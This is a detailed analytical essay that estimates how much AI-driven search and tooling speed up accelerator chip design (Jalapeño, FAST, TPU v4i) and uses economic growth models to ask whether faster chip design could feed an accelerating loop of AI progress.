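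In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, compares the nine months with an older norm of 18 months to two years. If that norm also starts at the first RTL, OpenAI took half the usual time or less. If it includes the architecture work, the fairer comparison is with Jalapeño's 16 months, which is only 11 to 33% shorter.

AI was one of several reasons for the speed. OpenAI's models helped explore circuit designs and shorten the cycle of testing and correction. Engineers wrote more than half of the core in XLS, a language close to ordinary programming that suits language models well. The team was also experienced, and Broadcom handled much of the physical design. Ho says the engineers avoided riskier technologies, such as stacking dies vertically, and used conventional tools for the final checks before tape-out. He expects AI to speed up later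 projects but does not promise another nine-month cycle.

A chip also needs more work after tape-out before it becomes a product. The B0 revision suggests that the first version left room for considerable improvement, and Tom's Hardware suspects it had design oversights. The time from mid-2024 to the planned first deployment is about two and a half years, within the two to three years that Google's engineers consider normal. That is still fast for a company's first chip, but the time saved is much smaller than the nine-month figure suggests.

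### Deployment

In August 2026, OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output to come late in the year.

Later reports disagree on whether deployment has begun. On 2 October, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* reported that the chip was being deployed internally but gave no date or number of systems. That could refer to laboratory systems. On 20 November, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* still described the first small deployments as expected in late 2026.

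CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (1 December) describes talks about installing about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in one data centre, though Reuters could not verify the talks. At 1,250 watts per chip, that would be up to 240,000 chips. As of early December 2026, Jalapeño is a working chip with measured results, but its use for customers is unconfirmed.

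## Searched and generational gains on one scale

A searched design and a chip generation can share a scale, namely the time the industry normally needs for the same gain. At a constant annual rate, this time is

years = ln(gain) / ln(1 + annual rate).

The 2.4x gain from FAST's shared design equals ln 2.4 / ln 1.4 = 0.88/0.34, or 2.6 years of progress at 40% a year. The table shows the same calculation for FAST's other averages and for the 52% rate of Google's TPU series.

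| FAST result | Gain in Perf/TDP | Years at 52% | Years at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared design for five workloads | 2.4× | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| A separate design for each of the five | 2.8× | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| A separate design for each of all thirteen | 3.7× | 3.1 | 3.9 |

The 40% column is fairer because it excludes the gain from Ironwood's 8-bit format. By this measure, the gain from the shared design is nearly as large as the 2.7-fold gain from TPU v3 to v4. Several corrections apply, some of which would raise the estimate and others lower it.

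### Delivered work and peak arithmetic

FAST's Perf/TDP counts finished inferences, while the TPU series counts peak operations. By the second measure, FAST's designs barely improve on TPU v3. Using the rated power and peak speed that Zhang and colleagues list for their two published designs, the gains in peak speed per rated watt are

FAST-Large: (131/0.4) / (123/0.5) = 1.33

FAST-Small: (32/0.15) / (123/0.5) = 0.87.

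Measured against the TPU series, FAST-Large would represent about ten months of progress and FAST-Small would be a step backwards, although both do 3.9 times as much work per rated watt on EfficientNet-B7.

Converting the TPU gains to delivered work makes more sense. Google measured a 2.7-fold gain in performance per watt from v3 to v4 on its production programs, and its fleet data show gains of 1.11 times from v4 to v5p and 3.65 times from v5p to Ironwood. Together these make a gain of about 10.9 times in seven years, or 41% a year. The measurements are not fully comparable, because the first covers only the processor and its HBM, while the other two include host computers and cooling. They still support a rate of 40% a year for delivered work, so the 2.6-year figure does not change.

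The choice of networks could also inflate FAST's gains. Three of the five in its smaller suite are convolutional, but Jouppi and colleagues report that such networks made up only 18% of the work on Google's inference TPU in February 2020. Recurrent networks made up 29%, Transformers 28% and multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type that FAST did not test, 25%. Weighting FAST's single-workload gains by this mix, without the perceptrons, gives an average of 2.4 times with short BERT inputs and 2.8 times with long ones. After the 15% loss for a shared design, the average is 2.0 to 2.4 times. FAST's reported 2.4 average for a shared design is therefore at the top of a narrow range. The 3.7 average, which EfficientNets dominate, is much less representative.

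### Manufacturing and the age of the baseline

FAST's gain excludes manufacturing progress, but the 40% rate includes it. Scaling tables suggest that factors other than the process node made TPUs roughly 4.9 times as efficient over eight years, an improvement of 22% a year. At that rate, a gain of 2.4 times takes 4.4 years. The search's gain therefore equals more years of progress after this correction, and would equal still more if the 22% also excluded the contributions of better memory and packaging.

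A comparison with a single generation depends less on averages. Google's attribution implies that design contributed a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 to the step from TPU v3 to v4. On a log scale, the 2.4-fold gain from FAST's shared design equals 1.5 (ln 2.4 / ln 1.8) to 1.9 (ln 2.4 / ln 1.6) design gains of that size.

The old baseline weakens FAST's result, because TPU v3 was more than three years old when the paper appeared and TPU v4 was already in production. If v4's design gain carried over to FAST's five networks, the shared design would have only a 1.3 to 1.5 times advantage over a v4-class chip on the same process, or about one year of progress at 40% a year.

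A real chip would also have arrived later. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that such projects take two to three years, so a FAST design begun in early 2022 would have entered service in 2024 or 2025. By then, progress at 22% a year would have yielded a 2.8- to 3.5-fold improvement over TPU v3, even without a new process. But Google could have run such a search earlier, since BERT, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet were all public by 2019. The resulting design would then have competed with the inference chip that Google's engineers were designing by hand.

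### TPU v4i, an inference chip designed by hand

That chip, TPU v4i, provides a useful, unplanned comparison with FAST's designs. It comes from the same company as FAST and has the same predecessor, TPU v3. Like FAST's designs, it is for inference only, and its 7 nm process is probably close to the sub-10-nm process that FAST assumed. The ratings below come from the TPU v4i paper by Jouppi and colleagues.

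| | TPU v3 | TPU v4i |
|---|---|---|
| First deployed | End of 2018 | Early 2020 |
| Process | 16 nm | 7 nm |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 123 | 138 |
| Rated power of the chip (W) | 450 | 175 |
| Rated power of the system, per chip (W) | 660 | 275 |
| Main on-chip memory (MB) | 32 | 144 |

Vengineer (2021), in *Google TPU v4i、Inference Onlyチップ*, summarises the paper as finding that TPU v4i is about as fast as v3 and has more than 2.3 times the performance per watt. This is consistent with the power ratings of 275 watts for v4i and 660 watts for v3, which imply a 2.4-fold gain at equal speed.

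Engineers had thus achieved a gain of 2.3 times in a working chip, close to FAST's 2.4, two years before the FAST paper. But their figure includes the move from 16 nm to 7 nm. Google attributes a gain of 1.5 to 1.7 times to the new process in TPU v4, which made the same move. Dividing 2.3 by these factors leaves 1.4 to 1.5 times for design. Using a general scaling table's figure of 2.1 times for the process would leave only 1.1 times for design.

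These remainders can be expressed as shares of FAST's gain on a logarithmic scale:

ln 1.5 / ln 2.4 = 46%, and ln 1.1 / ln 2.4 = 11%.

A second estimate comes from one of FAST's own experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues gave FAST-Large the 128 × 128 arrays of TPU v3 but kept FAST-Large's 128 MB memory and fusion. This variant is a rough stand-in for TPU v4i, which has the same array and memory sizes. Over the three networks tested, the geometric mean of the variant's Perf/TDP is 1.7 times that of the redrawn TPU v3, compared with 3.1 times for the complete FAST-Large. On a log scale, the variant therefore achieves a little under half of FAST-Large's gain (ln 1.7 / ln 3.1). Using it to represent TPU v4i assumes that TPU v4i's compiler could do as much fusion as FAST. The variant also has slower DRAM than TPU v3.

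A share of a third to a half seems most plausible, because the general scaling table probably overstates how much a TPU gains from a finer process. With that share, FAST's shared design would still lead a chip like TPU v4i by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 on the same process.

Some of that lead reflects what TPU v4i has to do in service. A reader's notes on *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* list requirements that use chip area or power without speeding up a benchmark. The chip keeps 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and adds 8-bit integers, so older models still run. It has to hold several models at once, and it needs spare capacity because production networks grow by about 1.5 times a year. It also has circuits that record how programs use the hardware, so engineers can improve the compiler later. A search that scores designs on five fixed networks does not reward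 such features, so its designers would have to require them.

### The same memory, different arrays

Both the engineers and the search arrived at 128 MB of shared memory. The engineers chose this size because it was "the knee of the curve" between performance and chip size. A smaller memory would have sent more data to HBM, and a larger one would have added area for little extra speed. Even so, the memory takes up 28% of the die. Logic took less area on the 7 nm process, so the engineers could also double the matrix arrays per core, and the new memory could supply those arrays with data.

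The match is less striking than it looks because FAST could choose only powers of two up to 256 MB, so the nearest alternatives were half and double the size. The two results also may not be fully independent, since Zhang and colleagues thank several TPU designers for their feedback.

TechInsights' *TPUv4 Adds Large On-Chip Memory* similarly attributes the lower power of TPU v4, the larger training chip, to the shrink to 7 nm and to shared memory that reduces wasteful HBM accesses.

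The search gave FAST-Large 32 × 32 matrix arrays, while TPU v4i's engineers kept 128 × 128 arrays and changed the circuits inside. The older approach adds the products in a column with 128 two-input adders in series. TPU v4i first adds them in groups of four and then uses 32 adders in series, which cuts the delay through the array to a quarter. Its custom four-input adder also skips rounding intermediate results. The adder takes 40% less area and 25% less power than the series of 128 adders, and lowers the matrix unit's peak power by 12%.

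FAST could not have found this improvement, because its design space includes the size of an array but not the circuits in it. A chip could have both small arrays and better adders, so these two gains might combine. The gain from the large memory is available only once.

### Why the gains do not multiply

FAST's gain of 2.4 times and TPU v4's design gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times both come from reducing the same inefficiencies, mainly idle multipliers and time spent waiting for memory, so the combined gain should be smaller than their product. If the two gains were independent, a chip with both would be 3.8 to 4.3 times as efficient as TPU v3 on the same process.

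A searched gain and a generational gain measured from the same chip can't simply be multiplied, because both may remove some of the same delay. Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds, 4 for arithmetic and 6 waiting for memory. Engineers add on-chip memory and remove 4 milliseconds of waiting, a gain of 10/6, or 1.7 times. A search that starts from the original chip removes 5 milliseconds of waiting, a gain of 10/5, or 2 times. Multiplying the two gives 3.3 times, which is impossible here because removing all the waiting would give only 10/4, or 2.5 times. If the search had started from the engineers' chip and cut the program's total time to 5 milliseconds, its gain would have been 6/5, or 1.2 times. The gain from Google's search over TPU v4 configurations also depended on the baseline, and was far larger over a novice's choice than over an expert's.

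The share of multipliers in use sets a ceiling on such gains. With full use of its multipliers, TPU v3 could run EfficientNet-B7 at most 6.75 times as fast. FAST-Large already keeps 61% of its multipliers busy on that model, so full use could make it at most 1.6 times as fast. Training large language models also leaves less room for improvement. Jouppi and colleagues report that one trained on TPU v4 at about 60% of peak speed on average, so full use would make training 1.7 times as fast. Decoding leaves far more multipliers idle, but memory bandwidth limits its speed, and rearranging the chip cannot raise that limit.

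A search gain is also a single step, while the 40% annual rate compounds. If a company adopted a design 2.4 times as efficient and then improved at 40% a year, it would stay 2.6 years ahead of its old path. Searching every new generation would not by itself increase that lead. If every searched chip had the same advantage over a manual design, the advantage would cancel when comparing one searched chip with the next, as it would for AlphaChip's layouts. The lead grows only if the search method improves or new workloads create new inefficiencies, as depthwise convolutions did for TPU v3.

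### Ranges and confidence

The table converts each range into years at 40% a year. The second row is an estimate based on the corrections above and on AutoTuring's 6% lead over the H200, which is in speed rather than work per watt.

| | Gain | Years at 40% | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated whole-chip search, against TPU v3 | 2.4× to 3.7× | 2.6 to 3.9 | Moderate |
| Simulated whole-chip search, against a manual design of its day | 1.1× to 2× | 0.3 to 2 | Low |
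| Searched parts in manufactured chips, effect on the whole chip | Under 1% to 5% | Up to 0.15 | Moderate |
| One TPU generation, delivered work per watt | 1.1× to 3.7×, average 2.2× | 0.3 to 3.9, average 2.3 | High for the average |

Confidence in FAST's reported range is only moderate because nobody has tested its simulator on chips with dozens of small arrays. Confidence in the range against a contemporary design is lower. That range depends on how much of TPU v4i's gain came from the manufacturing process, and a finished chip would probably lose some of the predicted advantage.

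Among manufactured chips, AlphaChip's block placement is estimated to cut the chip's power by at most 3% in Trillium, NVIDIA's searched adders to save under 1% of chip area, and Jalapeño's searched matrix units to increase work per watt by about 3%. All three estimates rest on assumptions about how a saving in one part affects the whole chip. Search could have contributed well over 5%, which equals about two months of normal progress, only if companies also used it on parts they have not disclosed.

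The average gain between generations has the best support, because measurements on production programs and in Google's fleet agree with the long-run trend across several chipmakers. The gain from any single generation is much harder to predict, as TPU v5p and Ironwood show.

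## Growth models: could chip-design gains reinforce AI progress?

Circuits found by automated search have been used in shipped chips, but they probably improve a whole chip by only a few percent. Even small gains could matter if each one made the next easier to achieve. Better chips would give AI companies more computing capacity to build more capable AI, which would then design still better chips. Growth models describe when such a loop speeds up progress and when it fades.

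### The links of the loop

The loop has five links.

1. AI tools do part of the engineers' work, which makes a chip design better or finishes it sooner.
2. A factory makes the chip, and other suppliers add memory and packaging.
3. Companies install the new chips beside their older ones.
4. Researchers use the installed compute, meaning the total capacity of the chips in service, to build more capable AI.
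5. The more capable AI does more of the work on the next chip.

The strength of a link is its elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input changes by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of a whole loop is the product of its links' elasticities, so one weak link is enough to weaken the loop. For example, a loop of five links with elasticities of 0.5, 1, 0.7, 0.8 and 1 would have a strength of 0.28, and a 10% improvement would lead to a further improvement of only about 2.8% after one pass through the loop.

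Engineers have long used chips to design newer chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites this as an example of an older feedback loop, and suggests that AI may differ in how much of the research it takes over. Each advance speeds up more of the work when AI does a larger share of it.

### When growth accelerates and when it fades

Most of these models start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

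Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, for example the work a chip does per joule, and Ȧ is its increase per year. L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ / A^β.

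If effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. Steady growth requires effort to grow too, at a rate that keeps L^λ and A^β in step. The returns to research effort are then

r = λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of effort.

If r is 2, each doubling of effort sustains two doublings of technology.

With AI, effort can itself depend on technology. Suppose it grows in proportion to A^s. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λs − β), which rises with A only if

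r × s > 1.

The table shows three cases with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r = 2. In each case, the first doubling takes 24 months.

| s | r × s | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 28.5 months | 33.9 months | Progress fades |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24 months | 24 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 20.2 months | 17.0 months | Progress accelerates |

Ord also describes the case s = 1, in which AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. Doubling the AI's efficiency then doubles the research effort, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

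*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, a "reproduction number" above which improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, so the 40% annual growth in chip efficiency is not evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. A growing number of human engineers could produce the same trend.

### What Moore's law implies about returns

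*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that steady progress in semiconductors requires ever more effort. With λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that if effort had stopped growing, the growth rate would have halved within about 15 years.

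The same history can support a more optimistic conclusion. Over the roughly 43 years to 2014, research effort doubled about four times, while transistor counts, at one doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings in transistor count per doubling of research effort (r ≈ 5), so AI would need to add comparatively little effort to keep progress going.

This value may not apply to AI-designed accelerators because it covers the whole industry's research, including work on manufacturing processes that requires physical experiments in factories. Transistor counts also kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, but energy efficiency benefited less. Returns to design alone could be much lower, as they were for Bitcoin-mining chips.

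### Three loops, separately and together

Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or helps produce more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each loop alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress.

| Loop | Probability |
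|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 65% |
| Chip production | About 80% |

The high historical returns to chip research are consistent with the second figure. But the figures are judgments supported by qualitative arguments, and they assume AI has already automated AI research. They also concern whether progress accelerates, not how soon. Even if the chip loops are more likely than the software loop to accelerate progress, they could take longer to do so because they involve factories and construction.

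Partly automating several fields might be enough to accelerate growth, because progress in each field speeds up progress in the others. Suppose a 10% improvement in software raises yearly software progress by 6% and yearly chip progress by 5%, while a 10% improvement in chips raises yearly chip progress by 6% and yearly software progress by 5%. If only one field improved by 10%, its yearly progress would rise by just 6%, so its growth rate would not increase. If both improve by 10%, yearly progress in each rises by about 11%, and growth accelerates because progress rises by more than 10%.

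*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such connections, together with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode with Korinek, one of the researchers, lists hardware quality as one of the model's loops. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

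A singularity here means that a quantity in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, and takes a singularity as a sign that some limit outside the model must apply first. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, so it doesn't show that automating 5% of chip research could start an acceleration.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

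Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the software loop from current data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 is how many ECI points a model gains when its training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The researchers assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year. One ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5 (about 15%).

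The researchers estimate that the actual gain is 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, when Anthropic's models had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. The researchers conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, although it seems to be getting stronger.

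That conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimated gain of 9%. But the 9% is probably too high, because the engineers rated their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4% per point, below even the lower threshold.

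These thresholds are for software, and Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in their basic model and leave hardware research to future work. Replacing the returns of 1 with the value of about 5 from Moore's law gives a rough threshold for chips of 3% per ECI point. However, AI would have to raise research productivity by that much across the whole semiconductor industry, including in factory experiments. If each ECI point raised productivity by 9% in only a fifth of that research, the total gain would be less than 2%.

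No published study measures this gain for chip research. In the closest evidence, OpenAI gave successive models the same task of speeding up two small open-source processors. At roughly 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra did best on average on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models did better at this kind of design, which the feedback loop requires. The simulated test allowed designs up to 16 times the original area, so the scores don't translate into gains for a commercial accelerator.

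AI could also produce a temporary spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts whose resource use adds up, where AI improves only one of them. If arithmetic and data movement each use half of a chip's energy, making arithmetic ten times as efficient improves the whole chip's efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Further improvements to arithmetic cannot raise the total gain above a factor of 2, so progress slows unless AI also finds ways to move data using less energy.

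### From compute per watt to more capable AI

A more efficient chip lets a company do more computation with the same electricity, but it does not by itself make a model smarter. The company decides how to use the extra computation. If all of it went into training, the 6.5 figure implies the following gains.

| Increase in training compute | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.6 |
| 1.4× | 2.2 |
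| 2× | 4.5 |
| 2.4× | 5.7 |

A searched design that is 10% more efficient would therefore add about 0.6 points, less than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. FAST's simulated gain of 2.4 times would add almost six points if a real chip achieved the same gain and the company needed it for training.

Companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Experiments can lead to better algorithms, but this path to AI progress is less direct and harder to measure. An inference chip such as Jalapeño mainly lowers the cost of answers, although AI agents that do research also need inference.

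Compute could matter more than the table suggests if the best algorithms work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute.

With an algorithmic efficiency of 100 and a training compute of 50, capability is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Doubling algorithmic efficiency leaves capability unchanged, while doubling compute to 100 raises it fourfold, to 100 × 100 = 10,000. If AI progress worked this way, better chips would remove a limit that better software could not.

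### A worked example

Suppose a new chip generation arrives every 24 months and is twice as efficient as the last. Manufacturing contributes a factor of 1.4 and design a factor of 1.43. AI might improve each design, shorten design time, or do both.

| Case | Calculation | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | (1.4 × 1.43)^(1/2) | 41% |
| Search adds another 10% to every generation | (1.4 × 1.43 × 1.1)^(1/2) | 48% |
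| Design cycle shortened to 18 months | 1.4^(1/2) × 1.43^(12/18) | 50% |
| Design cycle shortened to 12 months | 1.4^(1/2) × 1.43 | 69% |

In the last two rows, manufacturing still improves by a factor of 1.4 every 24 months. The calculation also assumes that engineers gain as much from a short design cycle as from a long one. If a shorter cycle leaves less time for improvements, the growth rate will be lower.

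The second row requires a new 10% gain each time. A single 10% gain leaves all later chips 10% better than they would have been, but growth then returns to 41%. After ten years, five successive 10% gains make chips 1.6 times as efficient as they would otherwise be.

Design time works in a similar way. If one project finishes a year early, the company gets one chip a year sooner. If every project takes 12 months instead of 24, annual growth rises from 41% to 69% and stays there. The growth rate keeps rising only if AI keeps shortening the cycle. For example, cutting it to 6 months and then 3 would raise annual growth to 142% and then 395%.

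OpenAI claims a year's progress on AMD's GPU blocks in under five months, which implies a speedup of at least 2.4 times. If all design work sped up by that factor, annual growth in the example would be about 82%, but the first improvements an AI finds may be the easiest.

### How short can a generation get?

If cycle times kept halving, from 24 months to 12, 6, 3 and so on, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years, which is impossible. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time (the time for one trip around the loop) falls rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential if the gains per generation keep increasing, but it never reaches a singularity.

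If each chip design relies on AI trained with the previous chip, each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least as long as designing, making and deploying an accelerator. Jouppi and colleagues put that time at two to three years, and AI can speed up only part of it. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip in about 16 months and planned to deploy it 13 months after tape-out.

| Design time | Time from tape-out to deployment | Total | Annual growth in the example |
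|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 13 months | 29 months | 37% |
| 8 months | 13 months | 21 months | 45% |
| None | 13 months | 13 months | 65% |

Even if design took no time, annual growth would rise only to 65%, unless AI also found larger gains per generation or shortened the later steps. Training the next AI model adds more time to each cycle. Companies can release chips more often than every 13 months by designing one while the factory makes another, but the newer design can't benefit from the AI that the unfinished chip will make possible.

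Some delays after manufacture have become shorter. A TPU v3 supercomputer was unusable until workers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables. Since TPU v4, optical switches have connected racks of 64 chips, and each rack can start work independently. Jouppi and colleagues report that this greatly shortened the time to production use without changing the chips' efficiency.

Software also has to be adapted to each new chip. Google has kept the basic structure of its training TPUs since v2, and Jouppi and colleagues say this stability makes it easier to optimise software and models for new TPUs. A search that proposes a very different structure could lose that advantage. AI-written kernels, such as those for Jalapeño, may reduce the work of adapting software, but engineers still need time to test them.

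### Factories, memory, power and the existing stock

Installing more compute requires factory capacity, memory and electricity, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. Suppose factories could make 1.2 million accelerators in a year, memory suppliers could equip 1 million, and the available electricity could run 900,000. A new design that matched the old one's speed with a third less power would let the same electricity run 1.35 million. But there would be memory for only 1 million, so a 50% gain in performance per watt would raise installed compute by just 11%.

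A chip design can help with more than one limit, for example by using a smaller die or less memory, but it can't replace a factory or a power connection. Local opposition can also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US datacentre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

How quickly a better chip raises total computing capacity also depends on how fast that capacity is growing. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, ignoring retired chips, capacity added within the past year makes up 2.3/3.3, or 70%, of the total. If all new chips were 10% faster, total capacity after a year would be 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. If capacity grew by only 40% a year, new chips would make up 29% of it, and the same improvement would add about 3%.

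Most of the growth in capacity comes from adding chips and electricity. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, that improvement accounts for 28% of the 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity, measured on a log scale. Raising annual efficiency growth from 41% to 48%, as in the worked example, would raise annual capacity growth from 3.3-fold to about 3.5-fold and shorten the doubling time from 7 months to 6.7.

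### Ricursive Intelligence's attempt to close the loop

Goldie and Mirhoseini, two of AlphaChip's creators, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI models that design new chips, which would then train more advanced models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). In the company's launch statement, Goldie argues that "the multi-year chip design process is holding back the field".

In *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, puts design time at 18 to 36 months for a 5 nm or 3 nm chip, and the average cost of designing a 3 nm chip at $600 to $650 million. Human labour makes up roughly 50 to 70% of design costs. If AI could do all of that work for almost nothing, a company would need to deploy roughly 50 to 70% fewer chips to recover its design costs. Faster and cheaper design could thus make specialised chips profitable in smaller markets, even without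 a self-reinforcing loop.

In October 2026, Infobae reported Goldie's argument that designing a chip in a week would allow custom chips for uses such as space and augmented reality. She also expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years. At the trend rate of 3.3-fold a year, capacity would grow about 390-fold in that time. Meeting that demand would take another 26-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year, on top of the efficiency improvements already included in the trend.

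Ricursive says it optimises a whole chip at once, while conventional tools divide it into dozens of blocks. This could find savings that a search within one block would miss, and would address a major reason why searched circuits have had small effects on whole chips. But even a chip designed in a week would need physical checks, manufacture, memory and installation. The more certain benefit of faster design is that engineers could choose a design later, when they know more about the models the chip has to run.

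Ricursive had raised $335 million by January 2026 without a commercial chip. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* objected that the company's case rested largely on its founders' earlier work, with no public benchmarks or products. That earlier work is some evidence in its favor, because Google used AlphaChip's layouts in several TPUs, and few other search methods have reached production. However, those layouts reduced wire length by only a few percent.

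Ricursive has since released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the model it uses in its design platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports that the model scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step software tasks. Four much larger models scored between 56.4 and 80.1. Coding ability helps with writing RTL and running design tools, but the benchmark doesn't measure the power, area or speed of a finished chip. As of October, Ricursive had announced no new contracts with manufacturers or dates for mass production.
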